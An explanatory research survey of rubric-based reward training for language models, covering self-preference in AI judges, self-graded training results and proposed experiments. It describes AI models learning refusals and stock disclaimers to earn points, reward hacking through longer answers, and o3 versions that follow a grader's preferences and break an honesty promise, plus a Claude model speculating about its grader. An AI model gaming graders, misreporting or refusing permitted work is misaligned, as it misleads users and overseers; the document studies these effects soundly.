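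None of these studies measured self-preference. Pombal and colleagues did measure it in rubric grading, but they did not train models or test other ways of combining the verdicts. We therefore don't know whether a rubric that is harder to game is also fairer.

Reducing gaming may conflict with reducing self-preference. In medicine, replacing separate verdicts with one overall score reduced gaming as much as ProRubric did, but an overall score gives a judge more room to apply its own preferences. ProRubric's paragraphs also require broader judgments than the criteria they replace. MetaRubric's checks might leave less room for preference, because a judge that has to confirm that the required content is present is less free to give credit when in doubt.

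Strict grouping, which gives credit only if an answer passes every criterion in a group, could help or hurt. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20 percent of the criteria its own answers fail and 10 percent of those other models' answers fail, and its errors are independent. If an answer fails two criteria in a group, the judge wrongly passes the group 4 percent of the time for its own answers and 1 percent for others. The ratio doubles from 2 to 4, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3. If the answer fails only one criterion, the gap stays at 10 points, and each false pass now gives the answer credit for the whole group.

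Researchers could find out which effect is larger without training anything. They could group the criteria in the HealthBench verdicts that Pombal and colleagues have already collected, then recalculate how much each judge inflates its own score. Testing ProRubric's rewritten paragraphs would require new verdicts but no new answers.

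## What developers report from models trained on rubric grades

A model can become cautious by hedging, refusing to answer, adding stock warnings, or giving the same safe answer every time. A rubric may encourage one of these and discourage another. The table shows the warfarin rubric applied to four new replies.

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "He should avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it raises the risk of bleeding. Acetaminophen is a better choice." | 0.72 |
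| The same advice with "may" and "might," ending in "but I could be wrong" | 0.72 |
| The direct advice plus "Always ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any medicine" | 1.00 |
| "I can't advise on medicines. Ask his doctor or pharmacist before he takes anything." | 0.40 |

Hedging doesn't affect the score, the stock line is worth 7 points, and the refusal scores little more than half as high as the direct advice. A change to a single criterion would alter these scores. For example, if the rubric took off 5 points for disclaimers, a model trained on it would learn to drop "but I could be wrong."

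### Stock warnings and refusals

The best-measured change is in stock warnings, which increased sharply when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model on rubric grades. Judges without a rubric, however, rated the model's answers no safer. This looks like the criteria compliance that critics of classroom rubrics expect from students. But the training rubrics gave points for disclaimers, so the result shows that the model learned what earned points, not that rubrics make models cautious in general.

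Medical rubrics seem unlikely to teach a capable model to refuse, because most of their points reward specific content, but a weaker model might learn to. Suppose half of a model's attempts at the warfarin question earn 0.72 and the other half recommend 400 mg of ibuprofen and earn −0.20. A refusal that earns 0.40 would score above the average of 0.26, so training would make refusals more common. Training would encourage the good answers even more, but a model that can't yet write them reliably could learn to refuse first.

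Safety rubrics can reward refusal more directly. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 in 2025, it had another model write requests meant to trick Kimi K2 into harmful answers. A judge then used a rubric for each task to label each attempt a success or a failure. If the reward depended only on that label, a model could get the highest reward by refusing everything, so developers who use such a rubric also have to reward helpful answers to harmless requests.

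### Kimi K2's rules against hedging

Moonshot discouraged caution on ordinary requests. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 wrote several responses and judged them itself by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. One general criterion favored short, relevant responses and a single clear answer when the user expects a choice. Moonshot also added strict rules to prevent reward hacking. The two it published forbid opening compliments, such as "Good question!", and sentences explaining why the response is good.

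Moonshot says its strict rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedging phrases such as "I might be wrong." It warns that the rubrics may therefore favor confident answers even to ambiguous questions, and that Kimi K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. But neither of the printed rules mentions hedging. Moonshot may have left out a rule, or the judge may have applied the ban on self-justification broadly.

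The warning is plausible, but Moonshot gives no measurements to support it. Kimi K2 could also weigh the rubrics against its own preferences when judging, so the rules may have had less effect than their wording suggests. A direct test would compare how certain the model sounds with how often it is right, before and after this stage of training.

HealthBench can push a model toward the hedging that Moonshot's rules would penalize. Its rubric for the headache of unknown cause gives 5 points for hedging. Both choices are reasonable in some conversations. HealthBench's physicians could decide case by case whether an answer should express doubt, whereas a general ban on hedging penalizes expressions of real uncertainty as well as empty disclaimers.

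### Do gains from self-grading hold up under other judges?

In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on LMArena, a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from human users. But self-grading was only one part of its training, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether self-grading helped. Two smaller studies provide better evidence.

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model graded the training answers. In others, the model being trained graded its own answers, so the judge changed during training. GPT-4.1 scored the test answers.

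| Training | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.147 |
| Grades from a frozen copy | 0.446 |
| Grades from the current model | 0.486 |
| Grades from the current model, with more random sampling | 0.500 |

The gains remained when a model from another developer did the grading. The best run beat GPT-5's score of 0.462, but the Qwen model had trained on conversations from the same benchmark, so it could have learned what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward without becoming better at medicine in general.

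Before training, Qwen scored its own answers at 0.288, while GPT-4.1 scored them at 0.147. Most of that gap probably isn't self-preference, because Kimi K2 scored them at 0.250. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher scores to weaker judges making more mistakes. Self-preference could explain some of the remaining gap between Qwen and Kimi K2, but so could Qwen's lower accuracy as a judge.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether training made the model a worse judge. Its agreement with physicians rose slightly after training with the frozen copy, from 0.670 to 0.675 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and also improved during self-grading. These results are reassuring about the model's general accuracy, but the physicians had graded other models' answers, so the check couldn't detect growing leniency toward the model's own.

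Scores for completeness and context awareness improved considerably, but the answers became longer and less clear. The answers kept growing until they reached the length limit, and the self-graded model's score kept rising after that. GPT-4.1 graded with the same kind of rubric as the training judge, so its scores can't rule out that a model exploited gaps in the rubric.

### What experts thought of the trained plans

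In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans and had people compare the answers. The training used 6,872 research goals that another model had extracted from machine learning papers, each with ten criteria based on the paper. A frozen copy of Qwen judged the plans, and it counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as avoiding vague proposals and unnecessary cost. Plans over 750 words lost points.

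Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time. All three preferred it in 31 pairs and preferred the original model's plan in two. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan on each question.

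| Question | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and rigorous? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

This is the strongest evidence that training on self-given grades can produce real improvement, because the experts made their own comparisons rather than just applying the training rubric. But self-grading failed on efficiency. Qwen judged that its plans became more efficient as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they became less efficient, and the experts' verdict on feasibility supports Claude.

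Qwen's overall scores for its own plans rose throughout training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from Claude's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led Qwen to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100, which is the one the experts saw. Without an outside judge, they might well have trained for too long.

A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored trained models' plans higher in machine learning, medicine and a mix of other sciences. The relative gains are 12 to 22 percent in the paper's abstract and 10 to 15 percent in its results section. The panel's scores are weaker evidence than the experts' preferences because, when the panel compared plans using the experts' instructions, its agreement with them was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

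### Do rubrics narrow the range of answers?

A rubric based on one paper could teach a model to prefer that paper's solution. Goel and colleagues print a rubric for grading plans whose goal is to improve the instructions that AI models read before using software tools. Some criteria restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others describe features the goal doesn't mention, including learning by trial and error and deciding when to stop by comparing successive drafts. A good plan that used another method could lose points on these criteria.

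The experts rated 84 percent of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so most don't seem to be arbitrary details. But they rated each criterion separately, so the ratings don't show whether the rubric as a whole allows several good approaches.

Making a rubric harder to game could make this problem worse. When a question and its grading criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn points by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the question from the paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. Its questions give away criteria at a rate of 3.7 percent, compared with 11.9 to 34.1 percent in earlier datasets. Models trained on its data won 58.1 percent of three-way comparisons, while those trained on RubricHub's science data won 28.2 percent. However, criteria taken from a paper's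 method may favor that method over equally good alternatives.

These results don't measure variety. To measure it, a researcher could have a model write 16 plans for each goal before and after training, then ask experts how many distinct approaches the plans contain. The researcher would also need to compare the model with a second one trained with a different reward, because other parts of training affect variety too. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K2's output more random early in training to encourage exploration, then reduced the randomness for more consistent answers.

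### Does self-preference speed up gaming?

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, so that training stalls and deteriorates sooner. The self-grading experiments don't test this. Ye and colleagues found that the current model was a better training judge than the frozen copy, but both were versions of Qwen3-32B. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, collapsed into repetitive text after about 600 steps, but it was also trained to match GPT-4.1's verdicts, so self-preference isn't the obvious cause.

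Goel and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with its own grades and then with grades from a larger Qwen model. Claude scored the results at 21.7 percent for the first run and 23.3 percent for the second. The larger judge was more capable and its run lasted twice as long, so either difference could explain the higher score.

The way training uses rewards also makes the prediction less obvious. If a judge adds the same bonus to all of a model's answers, the bonus cancels out in GRPO. Extra false passes don't cancel completely, because they help worse answers more. They narrow the better answer's lead, so random errors can more easily reverse the order. Favoritism does the most harm when it varies among a model's own answers, for example if the judge excuses failures only in answers written in its usual style.

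A fair test would use two models, A and B, and train each one twice, once with grades from a frozen copy of itself and once with grades from a frozen copy of the other. If $E_{GJ}$ is the share of newly won credit that an outside panel rejects when model $G$ trains on judge $J$'s grades, then the effect of self-grading is

$$\Delta = \frac{E_{AA} + E_{BB}}{2} - \frac{E_{AB} + E_{BA}}{2}$$

Suppose the panel rejects 40 percent of A's new credit when A grades itself and 30 percent when B grades it. For B, the figure is 25 percent with either grader. Averaged over the two models, the effect is 5 percentage points. Each judge and each model appears once on each side of the comparison, so a generally lenient judge or a model that is especially good at gaming wouldn't create a difference by itself. The researchers would have to repeat every run several times.

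### Developers' own tests of self-preference

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a test for self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the card, the test measures whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. The effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

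This is encouraging, since the label "your own" had a larger effect in the story experiment by Chae and colleagues. But a judge on a benchmark usually isn't told who wrote an answer, and a model that isn't swayed by the label could still favor its own style or overlook its own mistakes. The results can also depend a lot on the task. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 clearly favored its own unlabeled programs, but its results on HealthBench were mixed.

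Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers self-preference on decision tasks, and Anthropic has also released a benchmark that compares self-preferential bias in 16 leading models. Publishing such tests is useful, but a developer that grades its models with rubrics should also report false passes on unlabeled answers, separately for its own models and for others'.

Developers can also repeat an evaluation with an outside judge. When Anthropic measured whether models treat opposing political views evenly, it used Claude as the judge and checked a sample with GPT-5. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where Claude found the responses uneven and GPT-5 did not. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether both responses had comparable substance and presentation. Such disagreements show that the result depends partly on the judge, but they don't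 show which judge is right.

### Models that side with their grader

Training can also teach a model to take the grader itself into account. A model whose goal is to help its user and one whose goal is a high grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

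They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the users don't, the basic measure is

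$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences. Reversing the preferences cancels out the effect of any bias the model already had toward one style. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

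Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

In the most worrying test, the model could either keep a promise to be honest or break it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
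|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both times, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late version followed the grader. It was already breaking the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. But the rate fell to 9 percent after it read that honesty would earn a better grade.

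Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of this in newer models. According to Anthropic, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

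None of this shows that rubric training has the same effect. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, and the o3 versions had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. But researchers could use the same method to study caution by teaching one copy of a rubric-trained model that its grader rewards disclaimers while users want direct answers, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the model hedged mainly when it believed that hedging earned points, users couldn't rely on its hedges as a sign of uncertainty.
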